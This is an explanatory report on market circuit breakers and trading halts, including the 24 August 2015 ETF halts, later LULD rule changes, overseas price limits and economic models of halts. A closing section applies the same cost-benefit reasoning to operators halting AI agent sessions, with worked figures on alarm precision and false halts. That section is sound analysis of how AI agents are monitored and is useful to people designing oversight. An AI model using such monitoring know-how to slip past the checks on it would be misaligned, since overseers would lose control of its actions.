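E[Y₁ | halted] − E[Y₀ | not halted] = (E[Y₁ | halted] − E[Y₀ | halted]) + (E[Y₀ | halted] − E[Y₀ | not halted])

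The first bracket on the right is the effect of the halts on the funds that had them. The second is how much worse those funds would have traded even without halts. For the most-halted funds the gap is 24 − 6 = 18, but the ratio they would have had without halts, E[Y₀ | halted], is unobservable. If it would have been 6, the halts account for all 18. If it would have been 20, they added 4, and if it would have been 30, they made trading cheaper.

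The second bracket is almost certainly positive, and adjusting for a fund's normal liquidity will not remove it. All three groups had an average spread of 12 cents over the five following days. They differed in the shocks that hit them on the morning of 24 August, which also triggered the halts. Cornerstone's researchers did not try to control for other factors.

### Funds that track the same index

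Comparing funds with the same holdings controls for news about companies. SPY, VOO and IVV, for example, all track the S&P 500. According to Cornerstone, SPY and VOO stayed close to the price of the index future, with spreads about six times their usual width. IVV fell more than 20% below Friday's close and halted twice. Its spread was at times more than 250 times its usual width between the two halts, and still more than ten times after 9:50.

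IVV provides the best evidence from that morning that halts damage trading, because its worst spreads came after its first halt, while similar funds traded tolerably well. But IVV's order book was also unusually thin. By Gerig and Murphy's figures, order-book depth in the first minute of trading was about a tenth of its usual level for VOO, a thirtieth for SPY and a fortieth for IVV. In their model, the difference in depth between IVV and VOO accounts for nearly all the difference in their predicted risk.

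SPY never halted, although its order book had thinned almost as much as IVV's. Over 14% of SPY's shares change hands on an average day, compared with about 1% for IVV, so new orders probably replaced the missing ones much faster. This suggests that a thin book was not enough to cause a collapse and that the halts may well have made IVV's collapse worse, though the comparison does not show by how much.

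The second pair of ETFs, IJH and MDY, tracks the S&P MidCap 400, an index of medium-sized companies. IJH fell more than 20% and halted three times. MDY stayed roughly in line with the future, except for a while after IJH's first halt. From 30 seconds before IJH reopened until it halted again, MDY traded 6% of a normal day's volume, compared with 1% for the future. Cornerstone took this to mean that traders preferred MDY to the future for arbitrage against IJH.

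If so, IJH's halts put some of the strain on MDY. Jiang, McInish and Upson (2009), whose work Moise and Flaherty summarise, found more generally that when one security pauses, volume and spreads rise in related ones. This biases the comparison in the other direction, because if halts also harm the funds that stay open, the gap between the two groups understates the damage.

### What the options market adds

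Options on the halted funds went without firm quotes for longer than the funds were halted. Funds with one to three halts were closed for 35% of the half-hour, but their options had no firm quote for 60% of it. These options therefore lacked a firm quote for about two-fifths of the time their funds were open. For the most-halted funds, the share was more than two-thirds. Some delay is unavoidable, because a dealer has little chance to price an option on a fund that reopens for only 15 seconds at a time.

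When dealers did quote options, spreads were about twice their usual width whether or not the underlying fund had halted. This comparison probably understates the problem for options on halted funds, because the average leaves out the times when dealers had stopped quoting. Option spreads can also widen sharply without a halt. The average spread on SPY options rose from 33 cents to $4.22, although SPY traded throughout.

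Cornerstone found that when IVV was open, spreads on its options were similar to those on SPY and VOO options, even while the fund traded far below the index. Many IVV options lost their quotes while its price was plunging, but at other times their dealers seem to have had a reasonable idea of what the fund was worth, presumably from the prices of the index future and the other two funds.

Cornerstone proposed judging a halt by how well options on the fund were trading just before it. If they were trading well, traders already had a workable idea of the fund's value and the halt probably protected investors less, whereas a halt is easier to defend if the options were also in disarray. The firm left the test for later research. It also asked whether exchanges should let options keep trading while a fund is paused, provided other funds on the same index are still open.

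### Where prices went after a pause

Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return to the old band after a pause. To test this, they compared the last sale before a security's first pause of the day with its price about a minute after its last pause ended. They counted a reversal if the two were within 5% of each other (10% for Tier 2), and took a larger difference as a sign that the security's value had really changed.

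The data come from ordinary months in 2013 and 2014. For Tier 1, 83% of pauses in the 2013 sample and 87% in the 2014 sample ended in a reversal, but the samples had only 7 and 16 pauses. The Tier 2 figures cover 2,279 pauses in less than four months, of which 46% were reversals and 1% were lasting moves. The other 53% were set aside because less than $1,000 of the security had traded in the minute before the pause.

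Many of these pauses look false. But a false halt costs very little when hardly anyone is trading the security, so the number of false halts is a poor guide to their total cost. On 24 August the halted funds were trading at several times their normal volume, so each minute of a halt affected many more people.

The reversal test also counts some reversals when the price has kept falling. Suppose a Tier 1 share has a reference price of $100, trades down to $95, pauses and reopens at $91. The test counts a reversal because $91 is within 5% of the last sale. Moise and Flaherty acknowledge an error in the other direction: a shortage of buyers that lasts more than a minute after reopening looks like a real change in value. The first error seems more likely to matter in a fast fall with plenty of trades on the way down.

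Older studies, which Moise and Flaherty also review, disagree about whether halts calm markets. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) found that halts raised volatility. Corwin and Lipson (2000) found that traders use a halt to cancel old orders and submit new ones, but that spreads are wide just after trading resumes. Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002) studied Nasdaq halts in 1997 and 1998 and found that volatility and trading costs were higher when trading resumed after five minutes than when it resumed the next morning after a 90-minute halt. A halt can apparently be too short as well as too long, though traders in the overnight cases also had more time to think.

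Hardly any limit states end just short of the 15 seconds that trigger a pause, which leaves very little data for comparing near misses with pauses. Such a comparison should avoid the selection problem and isolate the effect of the pause, because a share whose limit state ends after 14 seconds must be very similar to one whose limit state runs to 15. Of the 181 Tier 1 limit states in the 2014 sample, about 163 ended within five seconds, 16 ran the full 15, and only two ended in the last five seconds before a pause. In Tier 2, 99.4% of some 963,000 limit states ended within five seconds.

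### Price limits in China

Chinese exchanges let a normal share keep trading during the day, but only at prices within 10% of the previous day's close. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) examines whether traders calm down as a price nears the limit or rush to trade before it gets there (the magnet effect). The paper uses trades in all ordinary domestic shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011 and reports 85,725 regressions, one for each day on which a share reached its limit after the opening.

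Each regression estimates the odds that the next trade will push the price further towards the limit, given the size of the last price change and controlling for recent orders, the market index, the spread and the depth of the order book. If the limit acted as a magnet, a rise on the way to the upper limit should make another rise more likely. In 72% to 73% of the regressions for rising prices, it made another rise less likely. On average, an extra 0.1% on the last trade cut the odds of a further rise by 23% to 24%. For falling prices, the equivalent cut was 19% to 21%. The abstract describes the effect as stronger for falls, but these averages are slightly larger for rises.

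Wan and colleagues conclude that price limits help to stabilise the market. Their main result doesn't establish this, because prices often slip back after a jump even on days when no limit is near. A large order uses up the cheapest offers and raises the price, then new offers bring it down again. To credit the limit, one would have to show that this reversal gets stronger as the price approaches the limit. Most of their tests found no change near the limit. For rising shares in bull markets, the reversal was no different on 83% of days once the price was up 9%. On the remaining days, it was weaker near the limit about four times as often as it was stronger, which is closer to a magnet effect, where prices are drawn towards the limit, than to a cooling-off effect.

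This sample also has a selection bias, which makes the limits look less effective. It includes only days when a share reached its limit. If traders stopped at 8% because of the limit, the study leaves out that day, so it misses the cases where cooling off worked best.

The study also ends when the price reaches the limit, before most of the cost to investors begins. Two other studies in Moise and Flaherty's review cover the period after that. Kim and Rhee (1997) found that daily price limits in Tokyo delayed the price's adjustment to new information and pushed trading into the following day, without reducing volatility. Chan, Kim and Rhee (2005) found that on the Kuala Lumpur exchange even a 30% limit kept informed traders away for longer and worsened the imbalance between buy and sell orders.

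## Before and after the halt rules were changed

Comparing halted funds with funds that stayed open leaves the effect of a halt uncertain, because whatever causes a halt also disrupts the fund's trading. Rule changes allow a different test. If the exchanges remove a suspected cause of needless halts, halts should become less frequent, especially in the securities and at the times that cause affected. The exchanges changed LULD in three main ways after August 2015, and each change allows such a test. The tests are rough, since markets also become more or less volatile for reasons unrelated to the rules.

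### Opening prices taken from quotes

Amendment 10, which took effect in July 2016, changed how the first reference price of the day is set for securities that open with quotes but no trade. It replaced the midpoint of those quotes with the previous day's closing price. In the earlier example, the old rule gave a security worth $98 an upper limit of $88. If that security had closed at $97 the day before, the new rule would give it a band of $87.30 to $106.70, which allows a bid of $98.

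The exchanges had good evidence for the change before they made it. According to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Tenth Amendment* (2016), most pauses were in securities that had not traded at or near the time of the pause. The exchanges then reran their records with the previous close as the first reference price and found that most of the pauses would not have happened.

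After the rules were changed, pauses fell from an average of 64.4 a day to 9.2, a drop of 86%, and pauses in exchange-traded products fell from 13.7 a day to 2.2. These are the exchanges' own figures for January 2016 to August 2018, published in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Eighteenth Amendment* (2018). They probably overstate the effect of the change a little, because the early months of 2016 were turbulent and 2017 was unusually calm. Compared with the 39 pauses of a typical day in 2015, 9.2 a day is a drop of 76%.

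*The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, a study by the SEC economist Hughes, gives a better reason to credit the rule. Hughes found that pauses became more than 75% less frequent, with the largest falls in Tier 2 securities and in the first 30 minutes of the day. The rule would explain this pattern, because thinly traded securities are the most likely to open without a trade, and a bad opening price causes most of its problems early in the day. A calmer market explains it less well, because it would also have reduced pauses in large companies and in the afternoon.

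The exchanges call a pause "unwarranted" when it has nothing to do with volatility. The usual signs are very wide or lopsided quotes and no trading beforehand. If the fall in pauses after July 2016 is a fair guide, about three-quarters of the pauses on an ordinary day before then were unwarranted. This may also explain an awkward result in Moise and Flaherty's study, which found more pauses and more cancelled trades in Tier 2 securities under LULD than under the older single-stock breakers. The SEC suggested in 2019 that bad opening reference prices could have caused this result, since the study covered the years before Amendment 10.

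The amendment reduced the number of halts much more than their cost, because it mostly prevented halts in securities that had not traded all morning, which few people want to trade. It would hardly have helped on 24 August 2015, because SPLV and the other funds that halted repeatedly were trading heavily between halts, and their problems came from the auctions.

On a morning like that one, the new rule can do worse than the old one. Suppose a share closes on Friday at $100, bad news arrives over the weekend, and on Monday it opens with a bid of $84 and an offer of $86 but no trade. The old rule would have set the reference price at $85, which is about right. The new rule sets it at $100, and with a 10% band nobody may trade below $90. The previous close is the better guess on quiet days, which are much more common.

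### One longer halt in place of several short ones

Amendment 12 was meant to reduce repeat halts. On 24 August, 257 securities halted more than once, and they accounted for 1,064 of the day's 1,278 halts. Excluding each security's first halt, 807 of these were repeats, or 63% of the day's total. If every security had reopened at a workable price the first time, the day would have had 471 halts.

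Amendment 12 took effect in November 2017, together with matching changes to the exchanges' auction rules and Amendment 13, which requires the central data processors to publish the auction's price limits and the number of extensions. Other venues may no longer resume trading after ten minutes if the listing exchange has not reopened. They must wait for its auction and for the new price bands. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* allows one main exception, which lets other venues resume without the listing exchange if it reports a technical fault.

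The new auction collar starts from the price limit that caused the pause. If the price was falling, the auction price may be as low as 5% below that limit and as high as the old upper limit. If orders do not balance within that range, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the collar by another 5% on the side of the imbalance. After the first ten minutes, trading can reopen as soon as the orders balance.

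In the earlier example, a fund pauses at $70 in the first fifteen minutes of 24 August, when its basket is worth $95 and its band is 10% wide. Its reference price is $77.78, so its upper limit is $85.56. During the pause, buyers place large orders at prices up to $95. If each extension adds 5% of $70, or $3.50, the new rules would work as follows.

| Time since the pause began | Highest reopening price allowed |
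|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $85.56 |
| 10 minutes | $89.06 |
| 10 to 15 minutes | $92.56 |
| From 15 minutes | $96.06 |

The fund reopens near $95 after about 15 minutes. Under the August 2015 rules, the same recovery would have taken a series of halts totaling at least 30 minutes.

The benefit of the new rules depends on buyers placing orders during the pause. If they don't, the fund stays halted on every venue until the orders balance, and anyone who needs cash has to wait. If the fund has not reopened by 3:50 p.m., it next trades in the closing auction. Reopening also now depends on a single exchange, which is a weakness if that exchange has problems.

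The reasoning behind Amendment 12 is strong, but there is little evidence for it. The exchanges reported in 2018 that prices after reopenings had been stable, including during that February's volatile trading. The SEC noted the following April that the exchanges had not yet published a data analysis of Amendments 12 and 13, and there had been no day like 24 August to test the amendments on.

In February 2016, the New York Stock Exchange also stopped accepting stop orders, which had added to the fall in prices. This probably made little difference, because brokers still offer them.

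### The narrowing at 9:45

The third change dealt with the wider price bands at the start of the day and the cluster of halts when they narrow at 9:45. Nearly 30% of all pauses came in the 15 minutes after the bands narrowed, compared with less than 10% in the 15 minutes before, when prices normally swing most. The exchanges reported that over 21% came in the first five minutes after the narrowing. That figure covers only pauses, but a trade association's letter applied it to limit states as well, and the SEC's order repeated the letter.

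This is the clearest evidence of false halts in the record. The exchanges found no rise in volatility at 9:45 that could explain the jump in halts, and the cause follows a fixed timetable, so it can't be mistaken for company news. The exchanges also conceded that they had no data when they first chose to double the bands, which they did as a precaution while they gained experience.

The exchanges could remove the jump either by keeping the bands wide all day or by making them narrow from the start. They chose narrow bands in Amendment 18, which the SEC approved in April 2019. They also stopped doubling the bands at the close for Tier 2 securities above $3.

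They wanted to prevent bad trades. Since July 2016, 44% of the trades that exchanges classed as clearly erroneous had taken place between 9:30 and 9:45, and for exchange-traded products the share was 64%. Tighter bands would have stopped some of them. Preventing these trades matters to market makers as well as to small investors, because a firm that fears a cancelled trade will offer less favourable quotes, as many did on 24 August.

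The exchanges applied the narrow bands to trading records from the first half of 2018 and estimated that the number of securities pausing before 9:45 would rise from 0.85 a day to 3.60, an increase of 2.75. At the time there were about nine pauses a day in total, of which roughly two belonged to the cluster after 9:45. By these estimates, the amendment would create more halts than it removed. The exchanges argued that the increase was only theoretical, since firms would learn to quote within the tighter bands.

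Nobody opposed the change. In the *LULD Amendment 18 ETF Comment Letter* (2019), asset managers and trading firms including BlackRock, Vanguard and Citadel Securities accepted the possibility of more pauses before 9:45 in return for fewer unnecessary ones afterwards. The SEC asked the exchanges to check later whether firms had changed their quotes.

Figures for later years give a partial answer. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), by the exchanges' operating committee, reports 6.8 pauses a day before 9:45 in 2024 and 7.3 in 2025. These made up 20% of all pauses in 2024 and 17% in 2025, up from under 10% previously. The counts include repeat pauses, whereas the estimate counted each security once, and pauses had become more common throughout the day. Even so, the increase evidently did occur in practice.

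Before the change, an average of 0.34 exchange-traded products a day paused before 9:45, and the exchanges predicted that this would rise to 0.94. The actual average was about 0.3 in 2024 and 0.6 in 2025, even though there were many more products by then. Market makers in funds seem to have adjusted their quotes, as the exchanges had hoped. The extra early halts are almost entirely in ordinary shares, mostly small ones.

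Narrower opening bands would probably have slowed the fall in prices on 24 August. On the simple assumption that a fund reopens at the price that stopped it, a fall from $95 to $70 takes two halts with 10% bands and five with 5% bands, at $90.25, $85.74, $81.45, $77.38 and $73.51. Those five halts would last at least 25 minutes, and the worst of the selling in SPY lasted about ten. A fund like SPLV might well have been halted at around $35 for those ten minutes and never reached $20. Investors with stop-loss orders would then have done far better, though the fund would have halted once or twice more on the way down.

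### Whether the plan worked on 24 August

Despite the number of halts on 24 August, SIFMA, the main trade association for US securities firms, told the SEC that the bands had limited "runaway stocks and panic selling or buying" that day and had worked again in February 2018. The exchanges reported that, in ordinary months, cases of an exchange cancelling six or more trades in the same security in one day fell from an average of 35.6 a month under the older breakers to 13.5 once LULD was fully in force.

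The asset managers and trading firms supported the plan too, but they told the SEC that the narrowing at 9:45 had impeded price discovery on 24 August, just as markets were recovering. The plan could have curbed the falls and still hindered the recovery. Like BlackRock in its own account of the day, the fund issuers who signed have a stake in blaming the rules, and the trading firms want exchanges to cancel as few trades as possible.

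### Pauses in 2024 and 2025

Pauses are frequent again. There were 8,787 in 2024, or 35.0 a day, and 10,763 in 2025, or 43.1 a day, more than on a typical day in 2015. At first sight, this cancels the gains from Amendment 10.

Before Amendment 10, most pauses were in securities that were not trading at all, but most are now in highly volatile ones. The LULD Plan's annual report sorts every security on every day by how much the midpoint of its quotes moves from second to second. In 2025 the most volatile group of Tier 2 shares averaged 0.189 pauses per share per day over 50,238 share-days, or about 9,500 pauses. That was nearly nine-tenths of the year's pauses, in less than 2% of all security-days. The proportion was much the same in 2024.

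Quote volatility is an imperfect sign of real volatility. In a small share with few orders, the midpoint can jump without any change in the company's value, and a halt can itself disturb the quotes. Even so, a halt is easier to defend in a share whose price is jumping than in one that nobody is trading.

Trading in large companies' shares is rarely paused. In 2025, the roughly 1,000 Tier 1 shares had about 0.4 pauses a day between them. All exchange-traded products together had about 1.8 a day, or 4% of all pauses, although they made up 38% of all securities. On 24 August 2015, they had accounted for 83% of pauses.

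The year included the sell-off of early April 2025, when the S&P 500 fell 4.8% and then 6.0% on successive days after the US government announced new tariffs, and rose 9.5% on a single day the following week. The market-wide breaker did not fire. The annual totals don't separate April from the rest of the year, but the average of 43.1 pauses a day was well above the median of 37, so a few bad days must have had a great many pauses. The operating committee concluded that the bands need no recalibration. That may be right, but its tables mostly count events and do not show where prices went after each pause, which is needed to judge whether the pauses were false.

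The exchanges also tried to narrow the bands for funds further. The NYSE Group's *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan* proposed moving nearly all exchange-traded products into Tier 1, which would have cut the band for those then in Tier 2 from 10% to 5%. The SEC rejected the proposal in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

### Breakers for the whole market in 2016 and 2020

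China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and dropped it within a week. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January. On the 7th, it hit the second limit within minutes of reopening, and trading lasted about a quarter of an hour in total. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

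The falls were real, since Chinese shares had been dropping for months. The breaker's design is harder to defend because its two limits were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, every holder knew that a small further fall would lock them in until the next day. Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt arrives. Four trading days are too few to tell whether they were right, because a market that has just fallen 5% may well fall another 2% without any breaker.

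The US market-wide circuit breaker halts trading when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, it halted trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The index ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%. It kept falling after three of the four halts but never reached the 13% limit, which would have triggered a second halt that day.

These were not false halts by any reasonable definition, because the news was bad and the selling was widespread. They did not turn the market around. They may have given buyers time to find cash, or they may only have delayed an unavoidable fall by 15 minutes. The contrast with China does not show that a wider gap between limits prevents a second halt, because the two markets differed in many other ways.

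### Halts caused by faulty systems

Two later incidents began with technical errors. On 24 January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange mistakenly left a backup system running, which caused its main system to skip the opening auction for many of its shares. The auction normally sets a share's first price by matching a large number of orders at once. Without it, the share prices of well-known companies rose or fell by several percent or more within seconds. Trading paused in dozens of shares, and the exchange later cancelled thousands of trades in about 250 securities.

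On 3 June 2024 the halt mechanism itself failed. The central data processor for NYSE-listed securities published wrong price bands after a software change, and trading paused in about 40 securities. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, which traded at more than $600,000 each, appeared to have lost over 99% of their value. The exchange cancelled the trades made at the wrong prices.

Both incidents produced halts without any news about the companies, but only the June 2024 halts were false. In January 2023, a mistake outside the halt system had made the prices wrong, and the halts rightly stopped more people from trading at them. In June 2024, the halted shares were mostly trading normally until the safeguard applied the wrong price bands. Changing the width of the bands or the length of the pause would not have prevented those halts. Wrong bands can also let through the trades they exist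 to block, as the Berkshire prices showed.

### Letting securities trade at the limit

In November 2016, an SEC advisory committee proposed the more radical change of no longer halting securities that reach the limit of their price band. A security that hit its limit would keep trading within the band for four minutes, and then the limit price would become the new reference price. For example, a share with a reference price of $100 and a 5% band that fell to $95 could trade at $95 or above for four minutes, and then between $90.25 and $99.75.

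If trading continued at the price limit instead of halting, market makers could keep buying and selling the fund at some price, options dealers could see a live market in it, and there would be no reopening auction to go wrong. The exchanges objected that small investors would trade at poor prices while the fund was stuck at its limit.

They had a point, especially about recoveries. For the fund trading at $70 whose basket is worth $95, 5% bands would raise the limit through the same six steps as in the cycle of halts. At four minutes each, the climb would take 24 minutes, not much less than the 30 minutes of halts it replaces. During the climb, anyone who sold at the market price would receive far less than the fund is worth. With the widening auction, trading in that fund would resume after about 15 minutes at a price near $95. The committee's plan works better when a price is falling for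 a good reason, because holders can sell at least some of their shares on the way down.

The SEC went ahead with Amendment 12 instead. Two organisations, the fund manager Vanguard and ICI, commented on the amendment, and one of them urged the SEC to approve it before considering the committee's idea.

A similar idea has now returned for overnight trading. US exchanges plan to open 23 hours a day, and in August 2026 the SEC approved price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., which are expected to start on 6 December. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), a security that reaches the edge of its overnight band will not pause automatically. It can keep trading inside the band, but the listing exchange may halt it if the band is clearly interfering with trading.

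The overnight bands use two prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. For a share that closes at $100 and falls to $90 after poor results that evening, the band runs from $72 to $120. Using two prices avoids a weakness in Amendment 10, which relies on one closing price even if the share has traded at a different price since. The exchanges gave this reason in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), warning that a single closing price may be stale by the time overnight trading starts.

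These bands, unlike the advisory committee's, do not move during the night. If news at midnight makes that share worth $60, nobody who has read it will pay $72, and trading will stop without a halt. A small investor who has missed the news may still buy at $72. The exchanges raised the same problem with the committee's plan in 2016. The bands also give low-priced shares little protection. Each limit must be at least $3 from the reference price for any share that closes at $1 or more, so a $2 share has no lower limit.

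Halts at night will also last much longer than daytime halts. If the listing exchange halts a security at 9:30 p.m., trading in it cannot resume before 4 a.m., six and a half hours later. The exchanges accept that the bands may limit price discovery somewhat, but they expect this to affect only a minority of securities. They call the arrangement temporary and intend to replace it with rules closer to the daytime ones, including bands that move with the price.

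## Theory and laboratory markets

The new overnight rules leave it to the exchange to judge when a halt would do more good than harm. The basic reasoning behind that judgment is simple, and it applies equally to the operator of a platform for AI agents.

### When a halt pays for itself

Suppose an operator notices something suspicious, such as a plunging price or an agent about to delete a folder, and puts the probability that it is harmful at p. If the operator lets a harmful activity go on, it causes a loss L. If the operator stops a harmless one, the halt causes a cost C. Letting the activity continue has an expected loss of p × L, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Halting is the better choice when

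p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

With a loss of $900 and a false-halt cost of $100, the threshold for halting is a 10% probability of loss. An operator who halts at that threshold breaks even although nine halts in ten are false, so a large number of false halts does not by itself show that a rule is bad. Most of the needless pauses that US exchanges eliminated in 2016 were in securities that hardly anybody wanted to trade, so the false-halt cost was close to zero.

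The formula assumes that a halt prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, L falls to $450 in the example and the threshold rises to about 18%. In most of the 773 upward halts of 24 August 2015, L was small because prices were rising towards the value of the baskets. C for these halts included the losses of everyone who sold too cheaply in the next auction.

Time also matters, because C grows with the length of a halt and p changes as information comes in. A halt may begin well above the threshold and drop below it once somebody has checked what happened. Continuing it after that point is excessive, even if starting it was right.

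### Rare harm and imperfect alarms

An operator rarely knows p and has to infer it from an alarm. Suppose a platform runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its alarm catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, so it stops 99 harmful sessions and about 5,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 99 out of 5,099, or 1.9%. Precision is this low despite the alarm's small error rates because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1.

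If each harmful session would cause a loss of $5,000, the alarm prevents losses of $495,000 a day, or about $99 for each false halt. The operator still gains as long as the average false halt costs less than that. A user who only has to click once to resume loses far less than $99, but a company whose payroll run stops halfway may lose far more.

A stricter alarm might catch only 80% of the harmful sessions but flag just 0.05% of the harmless ones. The table compares the two.

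| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions stopped | 99 | 80 |
| Harmless sessions stopped | 5,000 | 500 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 13.8% |
| Daily gain if a false halt costs $20 | $395,000 | $390,000 |
| Daily gain if a false halt costs $99 | about zero | $350,000 |
| Daily gain if a false halt costs $200 | −$505,000 | $300,000 |

The sensitive alarm is better only if a false halt costs less than about $21. Above that, the operator is better off letting 19 more harmful sessions through each day, unless a few of those sessions could cause losses of millions.

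Precision also depends on how common harm is. If an attack raises the share of harmful sessions to 1 in 100, the sensitive alarm stops 9,900 harmful sessions and 4,950 harmless ones, so two alarms in three are correct. A setting that stops too many harmless sessions on a normal day may therefore be suitable during an attack.

A cheap check before a full halt often helps more than a better alarm. Suppose the platform holds each flagged session for a few seconds, at a cost of $2, while a second test clears 95% of the false alarms and none of the true ones. Only 250 harmless sessions then go on to a full halt. Even at $200 each, the total cost is about $60,000 a day and the net gain is $435,000, compared with a loss of $505,000 without the check. The 15-second limit state in US share trading serves the same purpose and resolves most price moves without a trading pause.

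### Many checks and shared causes

If a long workflow passes through 20 independent checks, and each has a 0.5% chance of stopping a harmless workflow, about 9.5% of harmless workflows will be stopped (1 − 0.995²⁰). With 50 checks, about 22% will be stopped. To keep the share at 1% with 20 checks, each check could wrongly stop only about 1 harmless workflow in 2,000.

In practice, alarms are seldom independent, because two checks may use the same model or react to the same unusual but harmless phrase. The 20 checks produce an average of one false alarm for every ten workflows whether or not the alarms are independent. If they are, nearly a tenth of workflows are halted, usually just once. If the checks always agree, only 0.5% of workflows are halted, but each of those is halted 20 times. Correlation therefore concentrates the halts on fewer users, much as 79 products accounted for more than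 half of NYSE Arca's halts on 24 August.

Correlated errors also limit what an operator gains by adding a second alarm. Suppose the invented platform halts a session only when two sensitive alarms both flag it. If their errors are independent, false halts fall from 5,000 a day to 25, the pair still catches 98 of the 100 harmful sessions, and precision rises to about 80%. If the second alarm makes the same mistakes as the first, all 5,000 false halts remain and precision does not improve.

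False halts do the most harm when a single cause affects all users at once. If errors were independent, the platform would have 5,000 false halts a day, give or take a couple of hundred. A faulty update that stops every session on one day in 200 gives the same average, but all the halts come on the same day. Each halt then does more harm, because there are not enough people to review the alarms and users cannot move their work to another part of the service. Market makers had the same shortage of staff on 24 August.

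### How a halt can bring buyers back

The formula treats the probability of harm as fixed. In a market, that probability depends on what traders do, and the prospect of a halt changes their behavior. Economists disagree about whether this makes harm more or less likely.

The best-known argument for halts starts with willing buyers who hold back. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, point out that neither of the usual kinds of order lets traders act on everything they need to know. A market order goes through at once, but at an uncertain price. A limit order fixes the worst acceptable price, but the trader cannot make it depend on why the price got there. This hardly matters on an ordinary day. After a huge wave of selling, someone who thinks a fund is a bargain at $90 may pay $97 with a market order because other buyers arrived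 first, or may get it at $90 with a limit order only because a second wave of sellers is on its way.

Each buyer therefore orders less than he would like, or waits. With fewer buyers, the price falls further and moves more erratically, which makes the next buyer more hesitant. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999), in *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, summarise the remedy as a halt that gives traders time to learn how far sell orders exceed buy orders. If the exchange publishes that imbalance and then matches all orders at one price, a buyer no longer has to guess whether others will buy.

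Greenwald and Stein claim only that halts may help if they are properly designed. On 24 August the auction collars shut out many of the buyers who gathered during a pause, and the New York Stock Exchange stopped publishing order imbalances at 9:35. The halts therefore interrupted trading without giving traders much of the information that is supposed to justify the interruption.

Lauterbach and Ben-Zion (1993), in *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers*, studied the October 1987 crash in a small stock market that had circuit breakers and published order imbalances for an hour before each auction. The breakers reduced the initial fall in prices and the order imbalance at the next day's opening, but did not affect where prices ended up. This is what one would expect if a halt can remove a temporary shortage of buyers but cannot change what shares are worth.

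### How the threat of a halt moves prices

The main argument against halts is the magnet effect, in which the prospect of a halt makes one more likely. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed that traders who expect a halt will trade earlier than they otherwise would, which can make prices more volatile. Suppose a manager plans to sell 60,000 shares, 10,000 every ten minutes, so that new buyers can arrive in between. The market is down 5%, and a 7% fall will stop trading. To avoid being stuck with the shares, the manager sells all 60,000 at once. Other sellers do the same, so the price drops faster and a halt becomes more likely.

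Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive a magnet effect from investors' reluctance to hold borrowed positions in a closed market. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) sets out the steps in a simple market with one share, two groups of investors and a bond through which one group can lend to the other. Both groups see the same news but disagree about how fast the company will grow, so the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. Without a circuit breaker, the price is the average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If optimists with 90% of the wealth value the share at $100 and pessimists value it at $90, the price is about $99.

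With a breaker added, the market closes for the rest of the day once the price has fallen by a set percentage. If more bad news then arrives, an investor with borrowed money cannot sell and may end up owing more than the shares are worth. The optimists must therefore have repaid all their loans by the time the market closes. With nobody borrowing, the pessimists can no longer keep part of their wealth in loans, so they have to hold it all in shares. They will do so only at $90, however little of the total wealth they own.

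Both groups foresee this. As the price nears the threshold, the optimists sell shares to reduce their loans, and the price falls from the average towards the pessimists' valuation. The same bad news therefore moves the price more than it would without a breaker, which makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. The extra volatility is greatest when pessimists hold little of the wealth, because the price then has further to fall, from $99 rather than the $95 it would be if the groups were equally rich.

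In this model, one group of investors judges the company's growth correctly, while the other becomes too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad news. Near the threshold, the mistaken group tends to be the pessimists, so they set the price when trading halts.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang argue that how often an index fell 5% in a day before it had a circuit breaker badly underestimates how often a 5% breaker will halt trading, because the breaker itself makes such a fall more likely. An exchange that relies on the earlier figure may, they argue, choose too tight a limit. They also find that a tight limit makes the very largest daily price ranges rarer, as its supporters hope, but makes intermediate ones more common.

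The 2017 version starts from a market with no flaws, so it was unlikely to find that halts help. The later one leaves more room for a benefit. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), an economics blog post, a breaker can raise or lower investors' overall welfare, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate on mistaken beliefs. If most of the trading that a halt prevents is speculation, the halt may raise welfare. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy reviewed such models and judged that in most of them any stoppage is harmful, with exceptions such as a 1994 paper by Kodres and O'Brien on price limits. The exceptions generally assume a market that already has something wrong with it, which is also the situation of any exchange considering a halt.

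Two features of the model limit what it can explain about 24 August. Its market stays shut until the end of the day, which is much more frightening to an investor with a loan than a five-minute pause in one fund. The magnet effect also occurs only near a lower limit. Near an upper limit, the same fear of a closure makes optimists sell, which holds the price away from the limit. This kind of magnet effect therefore cannot explain the 773 upward halts. The auction collars explain them much better, though fear of another pause may have slowed the recovery.

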